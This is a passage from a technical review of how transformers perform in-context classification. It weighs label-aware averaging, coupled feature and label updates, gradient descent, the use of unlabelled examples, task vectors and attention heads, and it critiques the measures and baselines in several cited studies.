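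The scalars would be more informative than the pattern. If networks trained on different tasks all had a large positive $\gamma$ and a positive $\gamma'$ in most layers, that would be good evidence for label averaging. The scalars vary by task. Lutz and colleagues describe the recurring update as having "task-specific parameter schedules".

### Do the trained networks operate in the label-driven regime?

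The theorems about class separation apply only in the label-driven regime, where $\gamma$ is much larger than $\alpha$, and Lutz and colleagues don't establish that training reaches this regime. The high R² isn't evidence that it does, because the fitted update takes its scalars from the trained network, whatever their signs and sizes.

A simple measurement would be the share of attention that context examples give to other classes. A prompt might have 21 examples in one class and 43 in the others. If all features are equally similar, each example in the class of 21 gives the other classes the following share of its attention at the first layer.

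| $\gamma$ | Attention to other classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% |

In practice, some pairs of examples have more similar features than others. For inputs with seven Gaussian features, the inner product of two different examples has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the feature part of the score typically varies by about $2.6\,\alpha$. Labels dominate the score only if $\gamma$ is well above $2.6\,\alpha$. A network with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ of similar size could still classify well and fit the coupled update perfectly, but each example would average over a mixture of classes, and the separation theorem would not apply.

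### Would another algorithm score as well?

Lutz and colleagues did not apply the three tests to any gradient-descent predictor. They ran logistic regression and a support vector machine, but compared only their accuracy with the network's. The unrelated-prompt control shows that the scores depend on the prompt, but not whether a different algorithm given the *same* prompt would score lower.

Two good classifiers will have similar query gradients because both approximate the same boundary. Suppose two linear methods each estimate the true direction in a two-class task with an error of 13 degrees, and their errors are unrelated. Each method would classify about 93% of Gaussian inputs correctly, and the cosine of the angle between their gradients would be around $\cos^2 13^\circ \approx 0.95$. The correlation would be about as high. Methods that learn from the same examples also tend to make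 similar errors, which would raise it further. A value above 0.95 therefore can't rule out gradient descent unless gradient descent scores clearly lower on the same prompts.

The influence test is probably better at telling the algorithms apart, since two methods can find the same boundary while depending on different examples. A fair comparison would give gradient descent a separate step size for each layer, fit those step sizes to the trained network, and run all three tests on both rules.

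*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the evidence that language models perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. It criticized both the measures and the baselines used in earlier work. Untrained models, which can't learn from examples, had similarity scores comparable to those of trained models, so a high score evidently did not require in-context learning.

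Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in in-context learning and gradient descent, a difference they call layer causality. During a forward pass, each layer can depend only on the layers before it. Ordinary gradient descent uses an error signal that travels back from the output, so the change to an early layer also depends on later ones. When they designed a version of gradient descent without this backward dependence, its similarity to in-context learning rose considerably. How similar the two appear therefore depends on the choice of measure, the baseline and the version of gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues cite this work as a caution about evidence for gradient descent, but it applies equally to evidence for their own update.

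### Same outputs, different steps

Even a perfect score on all three tests would leave some doubt about which steps the ordinary network carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem in networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed causal tests, which change a network's internal states and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Passing a causal test is stronger evidence for an algorithm than matching outputs, but it doesn't rule out other algorithms.

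The transformers that Lutz and colleagues trained probably could not store the same computation in an entirely different coordinate system at each layer, because their tokens have no spare room and a residual connection keeps the tokens' old content in place. This makes it feasible to test the match more directly, by running the ordinary network and the update on the same prompt and comparing every token's vector after each layer. Lutz and colleagues did compare activations layer by layer in their 2025 study of linear transformers, but for the softmax networks they report agreement only at the output.

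Another useful test is to try prompts unlike the training data, because a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. They then reduced the key and query vectors in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data, but it often made different predictions on new structures, where the original was still almost always right.

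A simplified model can also outperform the original network. When Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its best match, the simplified model was faithful to the original except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. A researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network handled deeper nesting.

The coupled update could fail in similar ways. Doubling the length of all inputs quadruples the feature scores at the first layer, which would magnify any small differences between the ordinary weights and the idealised ones. Prompts with very unequal classes or many copies of one example would also be useful tests, because label averaging and error averaging give different predictions for them.

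### A narrower claim in the final abstract

Between versions, Lutz and colleagues replaced "label-aware mean-shift" with "geometry-driven algorithmic motif" and also weakened a claim about class separation. The abstract of *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier* describes a procedure that "provably amplifies class separation". In the final abstract, they write that it "can provably amplify class separation". The weaker wording fits the theory better because the proof covers only some members of the family.

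In a smaller change, the final abstract drops the word "standard" from the earlier version, which placed the update rule inside "a standard softmax transformer". Dropping it is fitting because the networks have a single head per layer, no MLPs and no normalisation, and are used only on synthetic data.

Using a single head matters most for the claim that the feature and label updates are coupled. One head has one set of attention weights, so features and label states must share them regardless of training. With two heads, a layer could use broad attention to move the features and sharp attention to collect the labels, or keep the features fixed and update only the labels. Training the same networks with a second head would show whether the coupling helps the classifier or occurs only because a single head forces it.

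## Whether unlabelled examples improve the prediction

The accounts differ on what an unlabelled example can do. In a single vote, it cannot change which class wins. Error averaging on fixed features leaves it out, because it has no error to average. Under the coupled update, it can shift the features of other tokens, and it also collects provisional class scores at the first layer and passes them on at the second. If unlabelled examples improve a network's accuracy, neither of the first two accounts can fully explain the result.

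Suppose all inputs lie on a circle of radius one. Class A has one labelled example at 0 degrees, class B has one at 100 degrees, and the query is at 55 degrees, slightly closer to B. With a similarity scale of 10, B gets 79% of the vote. We then add three unlabelled examples at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Each layer averages only the label states, with a step size of 1. In the query's class scores, A trails B by 0.03 after the first and second layers, then leads by 0.07 after the third, because A's label has reached the query through the chain of unlabelled examples. Without these examples, B stays ahead however many layers there are. This process is close to label propagation, a classical method for learning from labelled and unlabelled data together (semi-supervised learning). The classical method usually holds the known labels fixed, but in attention layers they can grow.

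Unlabelled points can help only if the positions of the inputs contain information about the classes. In the standard task of Lutz and colleagues, the positions contain none, because the inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution whatever the class directions are. The experiments on this question therefore need data with some cluster structure.

### Why one layer gains nothing

*When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies linear attention on two Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a unit vector that changes from prompt to prompt. Each input is $x_i = y_i\mu + \xi_i$, where the label $y_i$ is $\pm 1$ and the noise $\xi_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A missing label appears as zero.

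They prove that the best single layer, judged by squared error, predicts the sign of $x_q^\top\hat\mu$, where

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} y_i x_i$$

is the label-signed mean of the $m$ labelled examples. This is the best classifier for labelled data alone, at least when there are many labels, and unlabelled examples do not affect it.

The algebra explains why. Let the rows of $X$ be the context inputs and let $y$ hold their labels. The output of a single layer has the form

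$$x_q^\top M_1 X^\top y \;+\; x_q^\top\big(M_2 X^\top X v + m u\big),$$

where the matrices $M_1, M_2$ and the vectors $u, v$ come from the weights. Unlabelled examples drop out of $X^\top y$, because their labels are zero. They do appear in $X^\top X$, but that part of the output contains no labels. Swapping the names of the two classes reverses the right answer and leaves the second term unchanged. Since both versions of the prompt are equally likely, the second term can only add error. Unlabelled points reveal the axis on which the clouds lie, and a single layer has no way to combine the axis with the labels.

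Li and colleagues confirmed this with ten-dimensional inputs, $\sigma = 1$ and about ten labels per prompt. The accuracy of a trained one-layer network stayed the same even with about 10,000 unlabelled examples. Their error formula gives an accuracy of roughly 76%.

### What a second layer adds

For deeper networks, Li and colleagues use a layer whose scores compare only features. With step sizes $a$ and $b$, it computes

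$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + a\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_j^\top x_i)\,x_i, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j + b\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_j^\top x_i)\,y_i .$$

This is the coupled update without the softmax and without label agreement in the scores. With $S = X^\top X$, the two lines become

$$X \leftarrow X(I + aS), \qquad y \leftarrow (I + bXX^\top)\,y .$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives label propagation. The features stay fixed, and each unlabelled example acquires a soft label that later layers treat like any other. The last of $L$ layers then sums the labels, weighted by similarity to the query. Because $X^\top XX^\top = SX^\top$, the result is

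$$c\; x_q^\top \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(I + b_\ell S)\, X^\top y .$$

Feature propagation instead leaves the labels alone and makes $a$ so large that the old features become negligible. Each layer then replaces $X$ with a multiple of $XS$, and the query changes in the same way. Since $XS$ contains three factors of $X$, the powers grow very quickly, and the output is proportional to

$$x_q^\top S^{\,3^{L-1}-1}X^\top y .$$

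The exponent is 2 for two layers, 8 for three and 80 for five. A network of $L$ layers that uses both updates can reach a power of $(3^L-3)/2$, which is 120 for five layers. The coefficients of these powers cannot all vary independently, because they depend on at most $2L$ numbers.

Unlabelled examples help by improving $S$. In a long prompt, $S/n$ approaches $\mu\mu^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so the data vary more along $\mu$ than in any other direction. With $\sigma = 1$, the variance is 2 along $\mu$ and 1 elsewhere, so each extra power of $S$ doubles the weight of $\mu$ relative to the other directions. Two layers of label propagation can do better by computing $S/n - \sigma^2 I$, which approaches $\mu\mu^\top$ and so removes every part of the label-signed mean that does not lie along $\mu$.

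The labels then have only one job, to decide which end of the axis is positive. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The query falls on the wrong side with probability $p = Q(1/\sigma)$, and the labels choose the wrong end with probability $r = Q(\sqrt m/\sigma)$. The prediction is wrong if exactly one of these happens:

$$\text{error} = p(1-r) + r(1-p) = p + r - 2pr .$$

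For $\sigma = 1$, this gives an accuracy of 84% with ten labels and 73% with one. Even a classifier that knew $\mu$ would reach only 84%, so with ten labels, unlimited unlabelled data close almost all of the gap between the one-layer network and that classifier.

The trained networks of Li and colleagues behaved much as this analysis predicts. Most of the improvement came with the second layer, and five-layer networks closely matched an estimator that combines the label-signed mean with the direction of greatest variance. However, the reported accuracies are the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The theorem for finite-length prompts requires at least $8d\sigma^2$ labels, which is 80 in this setting, although the gains appeared with about ten labels.

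### Expectation-maximisation or gradient descent?

The same formulas can be interpreted as at least two algorithms. Li and colleagues relate them to expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and re-estimating the classes from those guesses. Starting from $X^\top y$, a layer can give every example the soft label $x_i^\top X^\top y$. Averaging the inputs, weighted by these labels, gives $SX^\top y$. Another round gives $S^2X^\top y$, and so on.

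Linear attention only loosely resembles expectation-maximisation. For two clusters centred at $\pm\hat\mu$, exact expectation-maximisation assigns an unlabelled example the expected label $\tanh(x_i^\top\hat\mu/\sigma^2)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Linear attention instead uses a multiple of $x_i^\top\hat\mu$, so a distant example can get a label of 5. It also changes the labels given in the prompt.

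Li and colleagues also note that their label propagation is related to the way linear attention performs gradient descent. With a negative $b$, it is exactly the residual update of von Oswald and colleagues, except that the missing labels count as targets of zero. The most useful two-layer solution has this sign. It sets $b = -1/(n\sigma^2)$, so that

$$I + bS \;\approx\; -\mu\mu^\top/\sigma^2 ,$$

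and a negative constant $c$ then restores the sign of the prediction.

The network of Li and colleagues differs from gradient descent in that it reads only the last layer's average, while gradient descent adds up the averages from all its steps. After many steps, gradient descent weights each direction by one over its variance. With $\sigma = 1$, the useful direction gets half as much weight as the others, so gradient descent on these targets would do worse than the one-layer vote. A gain from unlabelled data is therefore evidence against plain gradient descent, whether it skips the unlabelled examples or treats them as zeros. But a negative step in the label update would not show that a network runs gradient descent, since the best semi-supervised solution can use one too.

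### The test with softmax transformers

Softmax attention did worse than linear attention in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A single softmax layer failed to match the label-signed mean even when all 50 examples had labels, and five softmax layers did not beat five linear ones. A five-layer transformer with MLPs and normalisation did best.

This reverses the ranking that Dragutinović and colleagues found, probably because of the data. For two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin, the sum of the labelled inputs contains everything a classifier needs from the labels. Softmax attention can approximate a function of that sum only if its scale $\beta$ is small, since then $e^{\beta x_q^\top x_i} \approx 1 + \beta x_q^\top x_i$. The 1 adds the difference in class sizes to the vote. Dragutinović and colleagues used classes of equal size, but Li and colleagues drew the labels at random,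 so their classes were rarely equal.

Lutz and colleagues tested unlabelled examples in their own softmax networks. They first moved each input half a unit along its class direction, which opens a small gap between the classes. They then gave a five-layer network prompts with eight labelled examples and 0, 8, 24 or 120 unlabelled ones.

Its accuracy rose from about 75% to above 80%. According to the appendix, it exceeded 85%, compared with 75% for a linear support vector machine trained on the labelled examples. These statements are consistent, but they leave the gain uncertain, at between five and ten points or slightly more, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

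When Lutz and colleagues replaced the unlabelled examples with Gaussian noise, the network only matched the support vector machine. This is convincing evidence that the gain comes from the positions of the unlabelled examples and not from the extra tokens. It does not show that the coupled update produces the gain, because any method that learns from the arrangement of the inputs would lose its advantage on noise.

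Two other results support the coupled update. The weights show the same block pattern as before, and the ordinary and symmetrised networks agree, with an R² of 0.92 between their averaged probabilities, somewhat lower than in the fully labelled task. The two-scalar form of the update is a stronger simplification here, because centring is harmless only when every example has a label. Without centring, a constant added to the label block of the score matrix could make labelled examples attend more to one another.

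The coupled update suggests that any gain from unlabelled examples should arise after the first layer, once those examples have acquired class scores or their representations have moved. With 120 unlabelled and eight labelled examples, all equally similar to the query, the labelled ones get 6% of the query's attention at the first layer. This makes the class scores from that layer about 16 times smaller than they would be with the labelled examples alone.

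Lutz and colleagues also report that the transformer beat label spreading, a relative of label propagation that runs on a graph of similar points. Label spreading did worse than even the methods that ignored the unlabelled examples. That comparison is weak, because training had fitted the transformer to this exact task, whereas Lutz and colleagues did not tune the graph extensively. They did use a validation set to choose the regularisation for logistic regression and the support vector machine. One version of the label-spreading baseline used the similarity $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$ on seven standardised features. Two typical points then have a squared distance of about 14 and a similarity of less than one in a million, so each point is connected to little more than its closest neighbours.

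### Building new features first

Fan and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which unlabelled examples help the network build better features and gradient descent then does the classification. The first stage computes a similarity $\mathcal A_{ij}$ between every pair of inputs and forms the graph Laplacian $\mathcal L = \mathcal D - \mathcal A$, where the diagonal matrix $\mathcal D$ holds each input's total similarity to the others. If each input $i$ receives a number $f_i$, then

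$$f^\top \mathcal L f = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\mathcal A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

This is small when similar inputs have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $\mathcal L$ with the smallest eigenvalues therefore change little within a tightly connected group and more between groups. Their entries are the new features, a method called a Laplacian eigenmap. Fan and colleagues prove that one attention layer with Gaussian weights can form a normalised Laplacian, and that linear attention layers can approximate its eigenvectors. The second stage applies the error-averaging formula to the new features, using only the labelled examples.

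This construction shows that a model can use error averaging and still benefit from unlabelled data. Such a benefit rules out error averaging only on features that stay fixed.

Training the two stages together also changes what they compute. On points from a cylinder, the jointly trained network was five to seven percentage points more accurate than the same kind of classifier given the exact eigenvectors. The eigenmap is thus only a starting point for what the network learns.

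Fan and colleagues then compared their model with a standard two-layer transformer on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. Each prompt contained features of 100 images, 50 from each of two classes, and only three of the images had labels. Their model was more accurate, especially with little training data. The standard transformer did poorly with fewer than about 1,000 training tasks, improved sharply at around 1,200 and eventually came close to their model's accuracy. When the sharp improvement occurred, its representations of images from the same class also became much more similar to one another than to those from the other class.

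Both networks beat a gradient-descent classifier on the raw image features, but that classifier has no stage for learning features, so the unlabelled images don't account for all of the difference. The noise control of Lutz and colleagues is a cleaner test of their effect. The coupled update draws examples of the same class together, so the jump in class separation is also expected.

To test for eigenmaps more directly, Fan and colleagues measured what fraction of each image's nearest neighbours two representations share. After 5,000 training tasks, the overlap with the leading eigenvectors was 0.27 for the standard transformer and 0.30 for their own model, which was designed around the eigenmap. Both models' representations have some structure in common with the eigenvectors, but because the overlap is low even for the model designed around the eigenmap, it is weak evidence of which algorithm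 the standard transformer uses.

### Expectation-maximisation written into the prompt

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, construct a four-layer transformer that comes closer to real expectation-maximisation. It runs repeatedly and adds its current estimates of the class centres to the prompt after each pass, which they call chain of thought, although the intermediate steps are vectors and not words. The labelled examples provide the first estimates. After that, a softmax layer gives each unlabelled example $x_j$ a probability $p_{ij}$ of belonging to class $i$, and the next layers move the centres:

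$$\hat\mu_i \leftarrow \hat\mu_i + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\,(x_j - \hat\mu_i),$$

where $M$ is the number of unlabelled examples. Here each unlabelled example compares itself with the class centres. In the coupled update, examples compare themselves with one another.

Liu and Yang prove that, with $N$ labelled examples, $M$ unlabelled examples and enough passes, the squared error of the estimated centres is at most on the order of $1/(N + M^{1/4})$. The guaranteed benefit of unlabelled examples is small, since 10,000 of them lower this bound only as much as ten labelled ones. The theorem also requires enough labelled examples to place the first estimates near the true centres. Because it gives only an upper bound on the error, unlabelled examples may help more in practice.

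The training result covers only the first layer, which learns to measure distance while the other three layers stay fixed. The training targets come from a reference run of expectation-maximisation. This shows that gradient descent can fit the missing part of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that training on class labels would lead a transformer to it. In a small experiment with three classes, three features and five labels, the network became more accurate as the number of unlabelled points rose from 1 to 10 and then to 20. The gain was larger when the classes overlapped less.

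### Repeated passes through a tabular model

Li and colleagues also tried the idea on real data with TabPFN-v2, a pretrained transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. They gave it ten labelled rows and asked for predictions on ten unlabelled ones. They then added the unlabelled rows to the prompt, with the predictions as soft labels, and repeated this up to five times. Across 17 two-class datasets, mean accuracy rose from 68.84% to 73.21%. The first two repetitions produced most of the gain, and accuracy fell slightly on two datasets.

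The average hides a problem with unequal class sizes. The table shows the four datasets with the largest gains and one with balanced classes. The second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the larger class, calculated from the reported class ratios.

| OpenML dataset | Always choosing the larger class | Labelled rows only | After five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40983 | 94.6% | 79.7% | 92.8% |
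| 1464 | 76.2% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
| 40701 | 85.9% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| 1049 | 87.8% | 72.0% | 81.4% |
| 41146 | 50.0% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

On all eleven datasets with clearly unequal classes, the model was still less accurate after five repetitions than a rule that always chooses the larger class. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting that class more often. On the six datasets with nearly equal classes, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and most of it came from dataset 41146. Weighting both classes equally when measuring accuracy would show how much of the gain comes from better telling the classes apart.

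The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens inside a transformer, because Li and colleagues ran the loop outside the model. The baseline received no unlabelled rows, so the comparison does not test whether TabPFN-v2 would use them in a single pass.

### Separating the two paths

The noise control of Lutz and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that unlabelled examples improve the prediction in a softmax network. It shows that neither a single vote nor plain error averaging fully explains that network, but label propagation, feature propagation, expectation-maximisation and gradient descent on improved features all remain possible.

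Two changes to the trained network would help distinguish these explanations. Resetting the label states of the unlabelled examples to zero after every layer would stop them from passing on provisional labels, while still letting them shape the features. Holding the features of all tokens fixed would stop the unlabelled examples from shaping the features, while still letting them pass on provisional labels. If the gain survived the first change and disappeared under the second, the unlabelled examples would be helping mainly by changing the features, as in feature propagation or the account of Fan and colleagues. The opposite result would suggest label propagation. If both changes reduced the gain, that would be the best evidence so far that the network relies on features and labels changing together.

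## How class information builds up across the layers of language models

If language models repeat a label-aware average at each layer, the context examples of a class should become more alike with depth. The query should also grow more like its own class before the model selects a label. Researchers have found something like this in the query, although most of the separation between classes also appears when the prompt contains no examples. They have much less evidence about the examples themselves.

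### The query separates first and aligns later

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) followed queries from six datasets through the layers of seven Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. SST-2 has positive and negative film reviews, SUBJ has subjective and objective sentences, and TREC has six types of question. In SNLI, RTE and CB, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Most prompts had eight context examples. For up to 1,000 queries per dataset, they recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, which they call the query's hidden state.

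A language model chooses its answer by comparing the final hidden state $h$ with an output vector $E_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Between two labels A and B, it picks A if $(E_A - E_B)^\top h > 0$. This can fail because the hidden states of the two classes overlap, so no direction separates them, or because the classes differ along a direction other than $E_A - E_B$. Yang and colleagues call the first problem a lack of separability and the second a lack of alignment. They prove that accuracy can't exceed the share of hidden states that the best direction would classify correctly.

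This bound says little about large models. Hidden states in Llama 2 70B have 8,192 entries, and for 1,000 linearly independent vectors of that length, some direction separates any two groups perfectly. The separability score in the experiments avoids this problem, because it comes from a logistic classifier that trains on half of the hidden states and predicts the classes of the other half. The main measures of alignment are:

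- the accuracy that results from applying the output vectors directly to an intermediate layer;
- the cosine between the label direction $E_A - E_B$ and the main directions in which the hidden states vary;
- the share of the total variance that lies along the label direction;
- the distance between the class means along that direction, divided by the spread within the classes.

Yang and colleagues also compute an effective dimension, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal direction. It is low when a few directions account for most of the variation.

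In Llama 2 70B, separability rises quickly over the early layers and then levels off. Alignment then rises sharply, while the effective dimension falls. Without examples in the prompt, separability reaches almost the same level, but alignment rises much less and the effective dimension keeps growing. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 hardly changes separability but steadily improves alignment. Choosing examples similar to the query also improves alignment. The other six models show the same two stages.

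Most of the separation therefore comes from the model's ordinary processing of the query, and averaging over examples can't explain it. Alignment depends on the examples, but part of the gain probably comes from learning which words count as answers. Accuracy with and without examples differed by about 80 percentage points, which puts accuracy without examples close to zero. Guessing among the labels would give at least 17% on any of these datasets, so the models mostly didn't answer with a label.

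To find out which heads are responsible for each stage, Yang and colleagues switched off either the 10% of heads that attended most strongly to the previous token or the 10% that behaved most like induction heads. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 33.1% without the previous-token heads and to 2.5% without the induction heads, but only to 79.1% without the same number of random heads. Removing previous-token heads mainly reduced separability, while removing induction heads severely reduced alignment and left separability largely intact.

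A match-and-copy account would predict this order, with the model encoding the text first and retrieving labels later. However, an accuracy of 2.5% again suggests that the model stopped answering with labels, so it is weak evidence of how well the model matched the query to its class. Yang and colleagues identified induction heads by their attention to labels that follow earlier connecting tokens, regardless of class.

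The rise in alignment could also come from an operation that doesn't compare tokens. Suppose hidden states have ten independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class. The class means are at $+1$ and $-1$ on the first coordinate, and the label direction is the second coordinate. A layer then adds three times the first coordinate to the second in every hidden state.

| Measure | Before the layer | After the layer |
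|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 84% | 84% |
| Share of variance along the label direction | 9% | 66% |
| Distance between class means along the label direction, relative to the spread | 0 | 1.9 |
| Effective dimension | 9.3 | 1.9 |

These changes resemble the second stage in the language models. The context examples may only need to trigger an operation like this, or they may supply the labels through a weighted vote. The measures would be much the same in both cases.

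### From the class of a review to an arbitrary label

Arbitrary labels make the test harder, because a model can't succeed just by learning to answer "positive" or "negative". When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, the later rise in alignment was much weaker and accuracy fell.

*Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how models handle such labels, mainly using Mistral-7B and SST-2 reviews with labels such as "foo" and "bar". It divides the process into three stages, in which the model abstracts the relation between inputs and labels, matches it to the query, and decodes the result into an answer.

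For the abstraction stage, Sun and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in each layer and compared them with the output vectors of words. Some directions matched sentiment words such as "happy" and "sad", even though the labels had nothing to do with sentiment. The match was strongest at layer 15. Adding more of the "negative" direction raised the score of the label for negative reviews and lowered the other label's, so the direction influences the answer. But this direction contains only the class, so the model still has to get the link between that class and "bar" from the examples.

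The matching stage supplies this link. Sun and colleagues found that about 5% of the attention heads had a large effect on the answer. These heads attended to label words in the examples, especially those of the query's class. When the researchers swapped the heads' attention scores between the two classes, performance dropped by 90%. With only two labels, a drop this large means the model usually gave the wrong label rather than guessing. This is good evidence that the heads determine which label reaches the query.

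In the decoding stage, the model's confidence in the matched label grows over the remaining layers. The label feedback in the coupled update would produce this growth, but later layers could also increase this confidence without using the examples again. Blocking the query's attention to the examples in every layer after the matching stage would show whether the growth depends on further averaging.

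### A summary of the task instead of a comparison with each example

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed instead that the model compresses the examples into one direction that represents the task. Taking this task vector from an intermediate layer and inserting it while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

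At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted similar vectors from attention heads. Their method has three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Insert each head's average output into the shuffled prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

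The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads. In GPT-J, these heads attended most strongly to the examples' answers. Only some of them behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

A task vector can't classify by itself, because adding the same vector $v$ to every query's final hidden state changes the difference between two class scores by the same amount, $(E_A - E_B)^\top v$. Later layers therefore have to combine the vector with the query. This is easy to imagine when the task is naming capitals, since the model's weights already contain the answers. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the vector also has to specify which label belongs to which class.

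Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing heads. In each model, they compared the top 2% of heads of each type. These two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Heads that scored high on one measure still tended to score high on the other, so removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

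To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. Olsson and colleagues had used a broader measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did.

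Many function-vector heads seem to develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but they never saw a head change in the opposite direction. Gao and Gao report a similar order in the OLMo-2 models, which learned to copy repeated labels before they learned to match classes.

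These results don't rule out match-and-copy heads in classification. Yin and Steinhardt describe the query's correct answer as absent from the prompt, so copying a label couldn't produce it. Their two scores can also miss heads that match classes. The induction score measures only exact repetition, and the function-vector score uses a head's average output. If a head writes $u$ for queries of class A and $-u$ for queries of class B, its average output over balanced prompts is zero, even though each individual output identifies the query's class.

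### How single examples add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how a model builds a function vector from the examples in one prompt. They used ten tasks on words or characters, such as translating a word or changing a verb to the past tense, with models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. For each example $i$, they allowed the last token to attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then approximated the full vector as

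$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i ,$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, fitted across many prompts.

In Gemma-2 2B, the approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector and an average R² of at least 0.875. Inserting the approximate vector into prompts without examples reproduced most of the true vector's effect on accuracy. In ordinary prompts, later examples tended to get more attention, and the weights needed no adjustment for an example's similarity to the query.

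The content of the examples mattered more when some were ambiguous, such as verbs with the same present and past form. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, so they would have received 30% of the attention if it were spread equally. They received 61% in the intact model, but only 32% when Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from exchanging information. The extra attention to unambiguous examples in this task came almost entirely from that exchange, although in other tasks such examples received extra attention even without it.

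Wang and colleagues also tested whether the exchange helps by changing where the heads attend or what they collect there. They combined attention queries and keys from the intact model with values from a model without the exchange, and vice versa. Better-directed attention usually improved the function vector more than the change in values did. Replacing the query word mostly changed the total attention to the examples, while replacing the examples changed how the heads divided that attention between clear and ambiguous ones. Capitalisation was the main exception.

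Here, an example gains weight by showing clearly what the task is, whereas in the coupled update it gains weight by sharing a label with other examples or resembling the query. Wang and colleagues also explain this theoretically by proving that, in a simplified one-layer model with two possible tasks, any optimal solution that beats chance ignores ambiguous examples whenever the prompt contains an unambiguous one.

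Whether a task vector counts as label-aware averaging depends on how broadly one uses the term. In linear attention, the two don't really differ, because combining the examples into a matrix and then applying it to the query gives the same result as a weighted vote. But in softmax attention, the weights depend on the query in a way that no fixed summary of finite size can reproduce exactly for all queries.

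A task vector is therefore an average of vectors that contain label information, but it lacks the two defining properties of the coupled update. Its weights don't need to favour examples similar to the query, and building it doesn't require repeated rounds in which features and labels change together. The two accounts can also apply to different tasks, with task vectors explaining word tasks like these and similarity-based attention explaining classification with arbitrary labels.

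### Labels that already have a meaning

The averaging rules discussed so far treat labels as arbitrary symbols. Swapping two labels in every example therefore swaps the query's scores for those two classes, so a model that follows such a rule should adopt flipped labels as readily as ordinary ones.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested this with eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight datasets covering sentiment, topics, hate speech, paraphrases and inference between sentences. Krishna Kumar compared correct labels with labels that were swapped or, in tasks with more than two classes, shifted to the next class.

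The paper's "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly. The zero rate in every condition therefore doesn't support the paper's main claim that small models cannot override the meaning of labels.

The accuracy figures are more useful because, with two classes, any valid answer that is wrong by the original labels is right by the flipped ones. The table shows how often each model followed the labels in the prompt on SST-2, calculated on this basis.

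| Model | One flipped example | Four flipped examples | Eight flipped examples | Eight ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 23.9% | 32.0% | 44.2% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.7% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 94.0% |
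| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 16.0% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 84.2% |
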